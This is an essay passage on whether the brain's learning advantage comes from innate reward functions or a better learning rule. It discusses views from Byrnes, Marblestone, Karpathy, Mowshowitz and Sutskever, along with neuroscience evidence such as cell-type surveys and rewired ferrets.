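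Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist who runs Convergent Research, has taken up this theory. The Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain* (2025) sums up the view as "The brain's secret sauce is its reward functions, not its architecture."

This raises the question of how a genome could reward something abstract, such as other people's respect, if the brain has to learn what respect is. Byrnes's answer, according to Web Directions' summary of the conversation, is that the learning subsystem learns to predict the steering subsystem's innate reactions. For example, a circuit in the brainstem makes an animal flinch when something small and dark scuttles towards it. The learning subsystem learns what else tends to come before a flinch, which in a person may include the word "spider", and the word then becomes frightening too. The genome has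 to specify only the crude detector and the rule for learning predictions, and experience connects them to abstract ideas.

The distribution of cell types fits this theory. In their survey of human brain cells, Siletti and colleagues found that neurons are especially diverse in the midbrain and hindbrain. Regions with more types presumably need more genetic instructions. But the midbrain and hindbrain also control breathing, posture and eye movements, so the extra instructions may have little to do with rewards. The cortex also seems to start out less blank than the theory suggests, because the auditory cortex of Sur and colleagues' rewired ferrets didn't work as well for vision as visual cortex does.

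Karpathy doubts that rewards have much to do with human intelligence. In reinforcement learning, an AI system tries many solutions and becomes more likely to repeat everything it did in the successful ones, including steps that didn't help. Karpathy compares this to sucking information through a straw, and thinks that people learn this way mainly for physical skills, such as throwing a ball. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, disagrees, because assuming that people also use reinforcement learning for intellectual tasks helps him predict what they will do. This is fairly weak evidence, since a model can predict behaviour well without describing how the brain produces it. But Karpathy's criticism does little to weaken Byrnes's theory, because in that theory the brain gets most of its information from prediction, and rewards mainly influence what it pays attention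 to and tries to achieve.

Ilya Sutskever, another founder of OpenAI, thinks innate knowledge can't explain why people learn so well. In *We’re moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (2025), he accepts that evolution may have prepared us for seeing and moving. But people also learn mathematics and programming from relatively few examples, and both are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them. Sutskever infers that people have a better way of learning than AI systems do. He also suggests that emotions act as a built-in "value function", a running estimate of how well things are going, which lets people correct course before they know the final result.

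If Sutskever is right, the most important part of the innate design could be a fairly compact learning rule that AI researchers haven't found yet. This is the best argument that insight matters, but it is based on how people learn, not on the size of their genome. It may also understate how much help people have. A student who learns programming in a few months has had nearly two decades of experience and schooling, and people designed programming languages to suit human minds. Even a much better learning rule would presumably achieve more with more data and computation.
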